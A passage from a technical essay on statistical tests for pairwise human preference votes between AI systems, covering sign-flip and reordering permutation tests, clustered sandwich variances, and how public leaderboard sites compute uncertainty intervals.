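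This test is still exact under the strict null, because flipping single votes is then exact for any statistic. Under the average null it is only approximate, and its accuracy depends on the number of raters or items, whichever is smaller (here, the 20 raters). It can also fail when raters and items interact but have no average effects.

The variance formula matters more with flips than without them. Dropping the subtracted term from the usual three-term formula barely changes the standard error of the real votes, but it doubles the estimated variance of individually flipped votes, because they have no clustering. The t values from the flipped votes then shrink by a factor of 1.4, the cutoff falls from about 1.96 to 1.39, and the false-positive rate in the example rises to about 15%. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the two-term formula isn't robust when there is no clustering, but they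 see a use for it when the three-term formula doesn't give a positive variance.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

MacKinnon and colleagues also propose several versions of the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which gives the residuals in a cluster a common random multiplier. Despite its name, the version with random signs is very close to a permutation test when the statistic is a mean preference score:

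1. Calculate t from the real votes, using the two-way clustered error.
2. Impose the null hypothesis that the mean is zero, so that each vote is its own residual.
3. Draw a random sign for each rater, and multiply all of that rater's votes by it.
4. Recalculate t, including the two-way clustered error.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of the new values at least as far from zero as the original t.

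The flips are the same as in the test with an 18% false-positive rate, but the analyst now divides by a standard error that also adjusts to the item effects. In a regression with other explanatory variables, the two methods are less alike, because the bootstrap flips residuals and adds them to the model's fitted values.

The signs in step 3 can instead be assigned to items, to combinations of rater and item, or to single votes. The last two are the same if nobody judges an item twice. MacKinnon and colleagues prove which versions are valid in large samples under different patterns of correlation. In their simulations, the bootstrap tended to be much more reliable than comparing t with a normal distribution. It also worked better with the three-term variance formula than with the two-term one in every case they studied. They reanalysed a study whose data can be clustered by ethnic group and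 by geographic area, and found that the bootstrap can lead to substantially different conclusions from the conventional test.

This is probably the best default for a fully crossed collection with a few dozen raters, because it keeps all the votes and doesn't take the cutoff from a large-sample formula. It needs little computing for a simple mean, and *Fast and wild* (Roodman, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2019) describes boottest, a program that runs it in Stata. But its guarantee still holds only for large numbers of raters and items. The analyst should choose the version before seeing the p-values, since different versions can give different results.

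### Why the set of swaps matters

Even under the strict null, a test can reject too often if the analyst allows only some of the flips. Suppose the analyst flips exactly five of the ten votes each time, so that the relabelled votes never look much like the original ones. If B won eight votes, the scores add up to 6. After five flips, they add up to −4, 0 or 4. None of the 252 possible patterns reaches 6, so the p-value is zero. It is also zero if B won nine or ten votes, or two or fewer. Under the strict null, these results have a combined probability of 112/1,024, so the test would reject 11% of the time even at a nominal level of 0.1%.

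The full set of 1,024 flips doesn't have this problem because it forms a *group*, meaning that it includes flipping nothing, any flip can be undone, and one flip followed by another is also in the set. Every dataset reachable by flipping therefore has the same list of 1,024 values for comparison, and at most 5% of these datasets can be among the most extreme 5% of the list. The half-flips don't form a group because two in a row may change two votes or none, and neither result is a half-flip. Each dataset then has a different list for comparison, which doesn't include the dataset itself.

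Barber and Ramdas give a more extreme example. One observation may trade places with any other, but the others may not trade places among themselves. They choose a statistic that changes sign whenever two observations trade places. If the statistic is positive, every permitted swap makes it negative, so the p-value is 1/n, the lowest possible value for n observations. In their setup, this happens about 18% of the time for large n. With 100 observations, a p-value of 0.01 would therefore occur in almost one dataset in five, even though the null hypothesis is true.

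Analysts restrict swaps in this way for sensible reasons. Geneticists, for example, may exchange measurements only between people of similar ancestry. Barber and Ramdas show that if the analyst makes two permitted swaps in a row, and the permitted set includes the reverse of every swap, the false-positive rate is at most twice the stated level. For the ten votes, the two swaps would be flipping a random half and then flipping another independently chosen half. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, the analyst would require a p-value below 0.025.

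They also bound the false-positive rate for "balanced" permutations, which researchers use to compare a treated and an untreated group. A balanced permutation draws each new group equally from both old groups, much as the half-flips do with votes. In large samples, this rate is at most about double the stated level, but very small p-values, on the order of one divided by the sample size, may be meaningless.

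Flips by rater and flips by item form groups, so they meet this requirement. But they are invalid under the average null because they change the joint distribution of the votes, and no adjustment for restricted swaps can correct that.

### Practice in language evaluation

Researchers in language processing adopted permutation tests to handle another kind of dependence, between the two systems being compared. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, compared programs that find grammatical relations in text. Two programs tested on the same text tend to find and miss the same relations. Standard formulas that ignore this make the standard error of the difference too large, so tests based on them miss real differences. In one comparison, 49% of the relations that the first program reported were correct, against 64% for the second. A chi-squared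 test that treated the programs as independent gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20. Yeh then randomly assigned each response that only one program had produced to one of the two programs, and repeated this 1,048,576 times, which gave a p-value below 0.04.

Yeh acknowledged that all of these tests still assumed the test examples to be independent, and left that problem for later work. Preference votes avoid the dependence that Yeh dealt with, because each rater compares the two systems directly. However, shared raters and items make the votes depend on one another, which is the problem Yeh left open.

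The standard test in machine translation has changed little since then. In *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) compare two translation systems by randomly swapping their scores sentence by sentence, so that each relabelled system still has exactly one translation of every sentence. They repeat this 1,000 times. They state that the test requires exchangeability, but describe the null hypothesis as equal quality. If that means equal quality on average, it doesn't imply exchangeability.

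Thompson and colleagues use the p-values to evaluate automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. For each pair of systems, they calculate one p-value from human scores and another from the metric's scores. The metric's *soft pairwise accuracy* is the average of 1 − |p_human − p_metric| over all pairs, so a metric scores well if its p-values are close to the human ones. The annual WMT evaluation of translation metrics adopted this measure in 2024. Thompson and colleagues treat the p-values as approximate levels of confidence, not as claims of significance, so an exact false-positive rate matters less to them. But if the same people score many sentences, the human p-values will tend to be too close to zero or one, and a metric whose p-values are appropriately less extreme will get a lower score.

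Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, considered what to swap when testing which of two automatic metrics agrees better with human judgments of summaries. Their data form a table of summarization systems and input documents, which play much the same part as raters and items. A permutation test can swap the two metrics' scores for all summaries by one system, for all summaries of one input, or for single summaries. Deutsch, Dror and Roth expect conclusions from swapping by system to apply to new systems but only the same inputs, and the reverse for swapping by input. They recommend swapping single summaries, which they expect to generalise to both new systems and new inputs.

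The calculation for preference votes suggests the opposite, because swapping single entries reproduces almost none of the variation between rows or between columns. It therefore gives the weakest basis for generalising to new rows or columns. Deutsch and colleagues describe this method as swapping systems and then inputs, but multiplying a sign for each row by a sign for each column doesn't restore the missing variation, as the example with raters and items showed. Their statistic is a difference between correlations rather than a mean, so the size of the error could differ.

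Deutsch and colleagues measured power and the coverage of confidence intervals in their simulations, but not the false-positive rate of the permutation tests, so the simulations don't settle the matter. To measure power, they compared ROUGE-1, a metric based on shared words, with a degraded version calculated from only a random part of each summary. The permutation test that swapped single summaries detected the difference more often than a bootstrap that resampled both systems and inputs. The bootstrap had almost no power when they calculated the correlation from system averages. They take this as evidence for the permutation test, but a permutation test whose cutoff was too low would also detect the difference more often.

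Their results on confidence intervals are better evidence for accounting for both factors. They calculated a 95% interval for a metric's correlation with human judgments from half of the systems and inputs, then checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. For correlations between system averages, it did so 58% to 70% of the time when they redrew only inputs, 76% to 81% when they redrew only systems, and 82% to 98% when they redrew both. The 95% target they used for these rates is too high because the correlation in the other half is also an estimate with error. If the two halves are equally precise and the estimates roughly normal, a correct interval would contain it about 83% of the time. By that standard, redrawing only inputs is clearly inadequate, redrawing only systems falls slightly short, and redrawing both is somewhat conservative, as the pigeonhole bootstrap is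 for preference votes.

The newest of these tests combines a few human scores with many automatic ones. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) estimate the difference between two translation systems from a metric's scores on a large set of sentences, then correct the metric's bias using a smaller set that people have also scored. For each sentence, d is the difference between the systems' human scores and f is the difference between their metric scores. The test first subtracts the mean of f from every f. It then multiplies each sentence's d and f by the same random sign, which preserves the relationship between them, and recalculates the whole estimate, including the weight on the metric.

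The test assumes that the pair (d, f) is symmetric about its mean, so that any deviation is as likely as the equal and opposite one. A single preference vote is symmetric about zero whenever the systems are equal on average, because it can only be +1 or −1. Scores for whole sentences may not be symmetric even when their mean is zero, for example if B is slightly better on most sentences and much worse on a few.

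In simulations with symmetric data, 20 human-scored sentences and 800 others, the permutation test had false-positive rates of 4.8% to 5.1%. A test based on the normal distribution had rates of 6.9% to 12.3%, partly because it relied on variances and covariances estimated from so few human scores. The permutation test is the better choice for small samples of independent sentences.

But the simulated sentences were independent, and Gao and colleagues don't model disagreement between annotators. Giving each sentence one random sign is the same as flipping by item, which had an 11% false-positive rate in the example with 20 shared raters. A good metric could raise that rate. If it predicted half of the variance of the item effects and there were plenty of extra prompts, the item term would fall from 0.0040 to 0.0020. The rater term would stay at 0.0025, because a metric provides no information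 about how other people would vote. The flips would still miss nearly all of the rater term, which would now be a larger share of the total, so the false-positive rate would rise to about 15%.

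## Permutation tests for covariates, with missing ratings or few raters

Sign flips test whether one system wins on average. A developer may also want to know whether raters prefer longer responses. Response length is a *covariate*, a recorded feature that may help to predict the votes. An analyst can test whether votes depend on a covariate by reordering whole raters and whole items instead of flipping signs.

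Suppose the votes form a table with items as rows and raters as columns, and let d_i be how much longer B's response is than A's on item i. The analyst keeps each d_i in place, shuffles the rows of votes, so that the 20 votes on item 7 might now be paired with d_31, and recalculates the association between length and votes. If length doesn't matter, the association in the original order should look like the association in any other order. Each item's votes stay together in a row and each rater's votes stay together in a column, so every reordered table contains the same item effects and rater effects as the original, which no set of sign flips could achieve.

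However, reordering can't show which system is better. The table still contains the same 1,000 votes, so the mean preference score is 0.10 in every order and the p-value for the mean is always 1. The method can only test features that vary within the table. Length and topic vary across items, expertise varies across raters, and the side of the screen where B's response appeared can vary from vote to vote.

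### Adjusting for other covariates

With length as the only covariate, this test is exact if the rows and columns of votes are exchangeable given the length differences. Usually the analyst also wants to adjust for another covariate, such as topic. If B is good at code and writes long answers to code prompts, votes will favor longer responses even if raters don't care about length. Shuffling the rows would break the link between votes and topic as well as the one between votes and length.

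Guo, Toulis and Wang (2026), in *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering*, solve this problem for the regression

Y_ij = γx_ij + βd_ij + ε_ij,

where x_ij stands for the covariates to adjust for, d_ij is the feature of interest and ε_ij is the error. The null hypothesis is β = 0. Their main assumption is that, given all the covariates, reordering the rows and columns leaves the joint distribution of the errors unchanged. Errors made up of an item effect, a rater effect and a remainder satisfy it, provided that each kind consists of independent draws from one distribution.

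The large-sample theory of two-way clustering requires covariates and errors to be exchangeable together, and the numbers of raters and items to grow without limit. Guo and colleagues need neither condition, so a developer could deliberately choose prompts with extreme length differences. But they require that the spread of the errors not depend on the covariates, which the large-sample theory allows.

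The test has four steps:

1. Choose K ways of reordering the items and raters which, together with the original order, form a group. Guo and colleagues number the rows and columns at random, divide them into equal lists, and shift every entry k places along its list. Two shifts in a row make another shift, so the shifts form a group.
2. For each reordering k, remove from the data everything that the other covariates can explain, both in their original order and in order k. Both are necessary because a reordered vote carries the influence of its own item's topic to a new row.
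3. Calculate a_k, the absolute association between the feature and the original votes after this removal, and b_k, the same quantity for the reordered votes.
4. Take the smallest of the a values and calculate

p = (1 + number of k for which min(a_1, …, a_K) ≤ b_k) / (K + 1).

Step 4 uses the minimum because each reordering removes slightly different information, so there are K versions of the observed association. Suppose K = 19, the smallest a is 8.1, and only one b is larger, at 8.7. The p-value is then 2/20, or 0.10. If the a from that same reordering was 9.2, comparing the two directly would not have counted that b, and the p-value would have been 0.05.

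We can show that the test is valid by comparing its p-value with one that nobody can calculate. Under the null hypothesis, the removal in step 2 leaves only errors, so each a is a known function of the errors. An ideal test would calculate the minimum of all K functions for the original errors and again for each reordered set. Since the errors are exchangeable, the original minimum would be equally likely to have any rank among all these minimums, and the ideal test would be valid for any number of raters and items. The analyst can't calculate the minimum for reordered errors, but b_k is one of the K values in that set, so it is at least as large as the minimum. Using b_k instead of the minimum therefore can't lower the p-value, so the test rejects no more often than the ideal one, and usually less often.

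If the constant is the only other covariate, reordering does not change it, so all the a values are equal and the procedure becomes the simple shuffle described at the start. An earlier test, in *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019), also reordered rows and columns, but it used the residuals of a fitted regression. Guo and colleagues note that this approach is not generally valid in small samples.

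They also describe a less conservative version, which compares each reordering with its own observed association. Its false-positive rate is at most twice the threshold, so a threshold of 0.025 guarantees a rate of at most 5%. In simulations with 20 to 30 rows, the rate was close to 5% even with the ordinary threshold of 0.05. However, the guarantee requires as many raters as items, and few preference datasets have that many.

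### When the errors depend on the feature

Votes can violate the assumption about errors because they take only two values, so their variance depends on how often B wins. A vote has a variance of 1 when B wins half the time and 0.36 when B wins 90% of the time. If topic changes B's win rate that much, the spread of the errors depends on topic, and the test is no longer exact once the analyst adjusts for topic. The simple shuffle avoids this problem because it has no other covariate that could change the variance.

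Differences in taste are more serious. Suppose some raters like long responses and others dislike them. A response one standard deviation longer raises or lowers a typical rater's mean preference score by 0.2, and these effects average to zero over the population. Each rater's taste still shifts votes most on the items with the largest length differences, so the errors depend on length.

In the example with 20 raters and 50 items, the estimated effect of length would then have a true standard deviation of 0.082. Shuffling items gives only 0.069, because it breaks the link between length and each rater's taste. At the 5% level, the false-positive rate would be about 10%, rising to about 39% with 500 items because the item term shrinks but the error from sampling only 20 people's tastes does not. Rejection in such a case is correct if the null hypothesis is that length affects nobody's votes,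 but not if the null is that people have no preference about length on average.

### Simulated false-positive rates and power

Guo and colleagues compared their test with three methods that MacKinnon and colleagues had studied: a t-test with the two-term clustered variance formula, a t-test with the three-term formula, and the wild cluster bootstrap. They simulated tables with equal numbers of rows and columns. The errors had a correlation of 0.05 within rows and either 0.15 or 0.90 within columns. The feature was either normal or lognormal, with a few very large values in the lognormal case. Length differences may well have the lognormal shape, since a few responses are much longer than the rest.

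The table gives false-positive rates at the 5% level with 25 rows and 25 columns, from 10,000 simulated datasets:

| Feature | Correlation within columns | Reordering test | Two-term t-test | Three-term t-test | Wild cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.15 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| Normal | 0.90 | 1.2% | 6.2% | 7.8% | 9.5% |
| Lognormal | 0.15 | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.7% | 5.1% |
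| Lognormal | 0.90 | 1.2% | 7.8% | 11.6% | 7.2% |

The reordering test's rate never exceeded 5%. With 45 rows and columns, its rates were still only 1.9% to 2.5%, compared with 6.5% to 11.6% for the three-term t-test. The correlations of 0.05 and 0.15 are close to those in the invented preference data, so the first and third rows of the table are the most relevant. The wild cluster bootstrap did reasonably well in those two rows.

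A test that rejects so rarely might also miss real effects. Guo and colleagues describe the reordering test's power as comparable to that of the others, which is fair when correlations are weak. With a lognormal feature, weak correlation within columns and a true effect of 0.05, the reordering test detected the effect 80% of the time, the two-term t-test 85% and the bootstrap 68%. The description is less fair when correlations are strong. With a correlation of 0.90 and an effect of 0.15, the reordering test detected the effect 43% of the time and the two-term t-test 64%. The t-test's false-positive rate of about 8% is too high, but that probably accounts for only part of the gap.

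### How much a large table can reveal

Guo and colleagues also prove how large a feature's effect must be for their test to detect it with probability approaching one as the table grows. In a table with n rows and n columns, if both the errors and the feature have row and column effects, the feature's effect must be large compared with 1/√n. An ordinary regression with n observations has the same threshold, although the table has n² cells. If the errors have no row or column effects, the threshold falls to 1/n, the same as for n² independent observations. These thresholds assume that the errors have finite variance, which is always true for votes.

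The result is about how precision grows, and doesn't mean that a table of 50 by 50 is worth exactly 50 votes. Precision also depends on where the feature varies. For the fully crossed example with 20 raters and 50 items, the additive model gives these standard errors for the effect of a feature, measured as the change in mean preference score per standard deviation of the feature:

| The feature varies over | Example | Standard error | Effective votes |
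|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Difference in length | 0.069 | 211 |
| Raters | Expertise | 0.057 | 308 |
| Single votes | Side of the screen, randomized for each vote | 0.032 | 1,000 |

Rater effects cancel in the estimated effect of length because every rater judged every item, but item effects don't. The effect of length would have to be about 0.19, or almost 10 percentage points of B's win rate, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Quadrupling both the raters and the items would require 16 times as many votes but only cut the standard error for length by about half. The standard error for the side of the screen would fall to a quarter, because random placement isn't linked to any rater or item.

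Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in data on trade between countries. Confidence intervals were much wider for features of a single country, such as its remoteness, than for most features of a pair of countries. They treat the information in single-country features as proportional to n and the information in pair features as proportional to n².

For a feature that varies from vote to vote, the analyst can also include an indicator for every rater and every item among the other covariates. This removes the rater and item effects and lowers the standard error in the last row to about 0.027. The analyst can't do this for length, because the item indicators would explain all the length differences and leave nothing to test.

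### Missing ratings

Reordering is difficult when raters judge only some of the items, because a shuffled row may move a vote into an empty cell. Guo and colleagues restrict the shuffle to *fully observed blocks*, sets of raters and items in which every rater judged every item. An analyst can use several blocks, as long as no two share a rater or an item. The test remains valid at any sample size if the pattern of missing votes is independent of the errors, given the covariates. That independence would fail if, for example, people skipped the items on which they disliked B's response.

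Finding the block with the most votes is computationally hard, but an approximate search is good enough because a poor choice of blocks reduces only the test's power. The loss of power can be severe. Guo and colleagues prove that if a constant share of cells is missing at random, the largest square block grows only in proportion to log n, and the size of this block replaces n in the result on power.

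Suppose half of the cells are missing. With 100 raters and 100 items, the expected number of complete blocks of each size implies that the largest square one has 8 or 9 raters and as many items. With 1,000 of each, it has about 14. The larger table has 500,000 votes rather than 5,000, but its block has only about 196, compared with at most 81 in the smaller table. If 90% of the larger table's cells are missing, the block has only about five raters and five items, so the test would use about 25 of 100,000 votes.

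However, a block can be a single column, such as one visitor's votes on a website where visitors type in their own prompts. An analyst can test the effect of length by shuffling each visitor's votes among that visitor's prompts, and every visitor with at least two prompts contributes. Sparse data are a greater obstacle to testing a feature of raters, such as expertise, because this requires several raters with items in common. Much of the data is also lost when many people judge each item but few pairs of people judge the same items, because each item can belong to only one block.

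Guo and colleagues tried the method on survey data about trust in Africa, which MacKinnon and colleagues had also reanalysed. The table has 186 ethnic groups and 16 countries, and 92.4% of its cells are empty. Some of the other cells contain hundreds of people, so they kept only cells with at least ten and drew ten at random from each. Over 100 such draws, the median p-value was 0.76, so they found no significant link between historical slave exports and trust, unlike the original study.

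They then simulated data with the same gaps and no real effect. Their test had false-positive rates of 0.9% to 1.2% for three kinds of error, compared with 6.9% to 8.5% for the wild cluster bootstrap and 10.0% to 14.8% for the three-term t-test. This supports the test's validity on sparse data, but they don't report its power for this design. With so many observations discarded, a p-value of 0.76 is weak evidence of no effect.

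### A sign-flip version for unequal variances

Guo and colleagues propose replacing the reorderings with sign flips when the spread of the errors depends on the covariates. The analyst assigns a sign to each item and each rater, then multiplies every vote by the signs of its item and its rater. The procedure is otherwise the same, and it is valid if these flips leave the joint distribution of the errors unchanged, a property called *double sign symmetry*. Errors that are the product of an item value, a rater value and some function of the covariates have this property if the item and rater values are symmetric about zero.

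Under additive rater and item effects, flipping individual votes can change their joint distribution. Two votes that share a rater or an item have a positive covariance, and flipping only one of them makes it negative.

As with the overall mean, giving raters and items independent random signs reproduces no more variation than flipping single votes. For the effect of length in the example, a test using only these signs would have a false-positive rate of about 37%. Taking the minimum would lower that rate somewhat, but offers no guarantee when the symmetry fails.

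In Guo and colleagues' simulation of this version, the false-positive rate was about 1.4%, compared with 8.5% for the three-term t-test. But the simulated errors had unequal variances and no row or column effects, so the result doesn't apply to votes with additive effects. This version is appropriate only if there is good reason to think that raters and items interact without having average effects.

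### Flipping each rater's contribution

*Multivariate mixed models with model-free random effects* (Andreella and Finos, 2026) describes a test that can allow for differences in taste between raters, which the reordering test can't. The test uses a *score contribution* for each cluster, here each rater, which measures how strongly that rater's votes vary with the feature after adjustment for other covariates. It compares the sum of these contributions with the sums after randomly flipping the sign of each rater's contribution.

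In a test of whether raters favor the left side of the screen, for example, a rater's contribution is positive if B did better on the left and negative if B did better on the right. If some raters favor the left and others the right, the contributions vary more, and so do the flipped sums. The analyst doesn't have to specify a distribution for these differences between raters. The test requires a correct model of the average vote and independent contributions from different raters, and it is guaranteed to be valid only in large samples. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) introduced the method for independent observations and showed that it works in large samples even when the contributions are very skewed.

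Andreella and Finos simulated 6 to 50 clusters with 10 to 20 observations each. Their test kept false positives close to the 5% level. A mixed model did so only when it included the right random slopes, and a model with only random intercepts rejected too often. The test also stayed close to 5% when a fifth of the clusters had 150 observations each and the others had five. With ten raters, this would mean that two people cast 88% of the votes. With these unequal clusters, the test had nearly the same power as the correct model when the observations were weighted using a suitable mixed model, but much less when the weights treated observations as independent.

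A poor choice of weights may lower the test's power, but the test remains valid in large samples. The analyst still has to choose the weights before seeing the results. In brain recordings from 37 people, the fullest mixed model had convergence problems at 10 of 28 electrodes, and weights based on it led to fewer discoveries than simpler weights did.

For crossed data, Andreella and Finos treat each item as a separate outcome and flip the signs of all of a rater's contributions together. Each item then has its own average, which removes its item effect. In simulations with ten items, large item effects and no variation between items in the tested effect, the test again controlled false positives. It suits features that vary among the votes on one item, such as the side of the screen. But they acknowledge that if the tested effect itself varies over both raters and items, flipping by neither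 rater nor item works. For example, if one prompt strengthens everyone's preference for the left, the contributions of all raters who judged it are related.

Length causes a similar problem even without such variation, because it is constant within an item and the analyst can't separate it from the item effect. If the longer responses in a sample happen to be better for other reasons, every rater's contribution rises. In the earlier example where raters differ in their taste for length, flipping by rater would reproduce a standard deviation of 0.054 instead of 0.082, and the false-positive rate would be about 20%, compared with 10% from shuffling items. For a general claim about length, it is better to use a regression with two-way clustered errors or a mixed model that includes item effects and lets the effect of length vary by rater.

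Andreella and Finos's method assumes a linear model, which treats votes as ordinary numbers. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) builds on a version that also works for logistic models. That version fits a separate regression to each rater's votes and flips contributions based on the resulting coefficients. PIMAX can also adjust the p-values when the analyst has tried several specifications, such as length in words, in characters and as a ratio. It requires a reasonable estimate for each rater. If a rater always chose the longer response, an ordinary logistic regression gives an infinite coefficient, but Vesely and Andreella mention the option of a bias-reduced fit, which avoids this. PIMAX also assumes that raters are independent, so shared items remain a problem.

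### Very few raters

With few raters, there may not be enough relabellings to reach significance. Five raters have 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign gives a sum equally far from zero. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, so a test that flips signs by rater cannot reject at the 5% level. With six raters it can reject, but only when the observed signs give the most extreme sum.

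Shuffling raters has a similar limit. If two of five raters are experts, the "expert" label can be assigned in only ten ways, so the p-value can't be below 0.10. With four experts among eight raters, there are 70 ways, and a two-sided p-value can be as low as 0.029. Collecting more votes from the same raters would not lower these minimums.

To test a feature that varies over items, such as length, the analyst can shuffle the items instead. With three raters and 50 items, there are plenty of possible orders, and the test can be exact however few raters there are. But if people differ in how much they like length, a significant result may reflect only the preferences of those three people.

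## Ranking several systems from pairwise votes

A leaderboard that ranks dozens of systems fits a Bradley-Terry score for each one. It then needs clustered standard errors for many scores at once instead of for a single mean.

### Fitting the scores

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression without a constant. For each vote v, the analyst writes a row x_v with one entry per system: +1 for one of the two systems in the vote, −1 for its opponent and 0 for all the others. The outcome y_v is 1 if the system marked +1 won and 0 if it lost. After the analyst has fixed one system's score at zero, the software chooses the other scores that make the observed votes most probable. At those scores,

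Σ_v (y_v − p_v) x_v = 0,

where p_v is the fitted probability that the system marked +1 wins. The equation has one line per system, and each line requires the system's actual wins to equal the wins the model expects against the opponents it faced. If two systems both win 60% of their votes, the one with the stronger opponents gets the higher score. Many sites count a tie as half a win for each side.

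### The sandwich variance

The variance of the scores has three factors:

Var(θ̂) = H⁻¹ J H⁻¹, with H = Σ_v p_v(1 − p_v) x_v x_vᵀ and J = Σ_g u_g u_gᵀ.

H is the curvature of the log-likelihood, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values. Each vote adds to H, and votes on evenly matched pairs add the most. J is the estimated variance of the summed score contributions u_g = Σ (y_v − p_v) x_v, where the sum runs over the votes v in cluster g. Statisticians call the formula a *sandwich* because J lies between two copies of H⁻¹.

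Raters affect the formula only through J. If every vote is its own cluster and the model is right, J is close to H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹, the variance that standard software reports. If each rater is a cluster, the analyst sums each rater's contributions before multiplying. When several raters also judge the same prompts, J takes the three-term form of two-way clustering.

Take an invented example with three systems and 100 votes on each pair. A beats B in 60 votes and C in 60, while B and C win 50 each against one another. The fitted scores are 0.405 for A and 0 for B and C. Of the 300 votes, 180 come from people who voted once. The other 120 come from four people who each cast ten votes on every pair:

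| Voter | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Extra wins for A, B, C | Effect on A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 | +6, −3, −3 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −6, +3, +3 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −3, −3, +6 | −0.123 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 | +3, +3, −6 | +0.123 |

Each entry of u_g is a system's number of extra wins, meaning its actual wins minus the wins the model expects. The model expects A to win 12 of its 20 votes from each of these voters. Voter 1 gave A 18, so A has six extra wins from that voter. Multiplying u_g by H⁻¹ converts extra wins into effects on the scores. Each extra win for A adds 0.0276 to A's lead over C, and each extra win for B adds 0.0135.

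The variance of A's lead over C is the sum of the squared effects. The four prolific voters contribute 0.062 and the 180 single votes 0.017, which gives a standard error of 0.28. If all 300 votes were independent, the four voters' contribution would be 0.011 and the standard error 0.17. Clustering by rater therefore raises the p-value for the lead from 0.015 to 0.15.

Even this correction understates the uncertainty, because four of the 184 clusters supply 79% of the variance. A standard approximation for unequal clusters gives about 6 degrees of freedom, so the 5% cutoff should be about 2.4 instead of 1.96.

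### Modeling raters' tastes

Cattelan reviews models that describe the dependence directly. Rater s has a personal score θ_i + U_si for option i, where the random effect U_si is that rater's departure from the average. The rater's choice between i and j then depends on

θ_i − θ_j + U_si − U_sj.

Two votes by one rater are correlated if they share an option, because both depend on the rater's random effect for that option. If the random effects are independent, a rater's vote on A against B is correlated with their vote on A against C but independent of their vote on C against D. Cattelan points out that some earlier models correlated only a person's repeated votes on the same pair. In those models, a student's votes on London against Paris and London against Milan would be uncorrelated, even if a dislike of big cities affected both.

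The random effects are often correlated. Cattelan estimated a correlation of 0.72 between students' tastes for Barcelona and Milan, and −0.50 between Paris and St. Gallen. Votes measure only differences between options, so these values depend partly on which constraint the analyst chooses. Under another constraint that fits the data equally well, the correlation between Paris and St. Gallen is −0.69.

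On a large leaderboard, how much clustering by rater matters depends on the correlations between a rater's tastes for different systems. With 50 systems and random pairings, two votes by the same person share a system only about 8% of the time, so the votes would be nearly independent if those tastes were unrelated. But a preference for long answers affects a person's votes on every pair where one system writes longer answers than the other.

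Comparisons can be dependent even when they don't share a rater. In contests between animals, for example, two fights that involve the same animal are related, and Cattelan describes a random effect for each animal. A leaderboard usually doesn't need these random effects because every system has its own score. They would matter if an analyst replaced the scores with features, such as a model's size, because votes on the same system would share any effects the features leave out.

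Random effects make the model hard to fit. The probability of one student's 15 votes is an integral over all the tastes the student might have, and the university data require 303 such integrals. *Pairwise likelihood* avoids them by multiplying the joint probabilities of pairs of votes from the same rater, each of which needs only a two-dimensional normal distribution. These pairs overlap, so their product isn't a likelihood and its curvature alone gives the wrong standard errors. Cattelan therefore uses a sandwich estimator and sums its middle term by rater.

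She compared pairwise likelihood with full maximum likelihood and a *limited information* method, which first estimates win rates and correlations between votes and then finds the parameters that best match them. The simulated data had four options and 100 raters, each of whom made all six comparisons. In a simple model, all three methods performed about equally well. In a model with more sources of variation, the estimates of one option's score had a standard deviation of 0.32 with maximum likelihood, 0.35 with pairwise likelihood and 0.51 with limited information. The largest average bias in any parameter was 16% for pairwise likelihood and 44% for limited information. Maximum likelihood did best overall, but its software sometimes stopped before reaching the maximum.

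The simulation doesn't include a model that ignores dependence, but the university data give an idea of the effect of ignoring it. When Cattelan treated the comparisons as independent, London's lead over Stockholm was 23 times its standard error, compared with 15 times when the model allowed for correlated tastes.

These models suit a small number of options that each rater compares many times. With 116 systems, they would require estimating 6,670 correlations from raters who may vote only a few times. The clustered sandwich estimator is much more practical for a public leaderboard.

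### What public voting sites do

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) computed the site's intervals from about 240,000 votes by 90,000 users. They considered a bootstrap and a sandwich variance estimator, and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. They present it as the usual robust variance for logistic regression, which treats each vote as its own cluster. They used IP addresses to detect anomalous users, but not to group votes. Grouping may still matter even though users cast only 2.7 votes on average, because a few very active users can dominate the variance.

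The site, now called LMArena, has changed its method since then. According to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, it reports a ranking based on the end points of bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap accounts for repeat voters only if it resamples users and keeps each user's votes together, and it is unclear whether LMArena's does. Arena data can be grouped this way. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, resampled voters in one of their analyses of a public log of 1.8 million Arena votes.

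CoArena, a site where two AI agents carry out the same computer task and people vote on the results, clusters votes by judge. Its makers, Kovuru and Jannu (2026), explain in *CoArena* that they do this because one judge casts many votes and has leanings that affect all of them. They don't cluster by task because users submit each task only once, so every task would be a cluster of one. This is right if the tasks are unrelated. But if one person submits twenty similar spreadsheet tasks and other people judge them, those votes are related through the submitter, and the site would need to cluster by submitter as well.

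Kovuru and Jannu report no gap between clustered and ordinary intervals. Their worked example has 211 votes from 211 judges, so the two kinds of interval coincide by construction, and all of their numbers are illustrative. They say that in a young arena a few people make most of the judgments, which is when the gap should be large. CoArena publishes no interval if the number of judges doesn't exceed the number of scores. This rule catches extreme cases but would miss the example with three systems, where four of the 184 voters determined most of the variance.

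In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) study how formatting and language relate to votes on compar:IA, the French government's arena. They computed intervals for 116 models by bootstrapping individual battles (votes on a pair of answers) 1,000 times. They acknowledge that this treats battles as independent and can't account for users who vote more than once. They also resampled whole weeks, but describe this as a check for changes over time that doesn't replace clustering by user.

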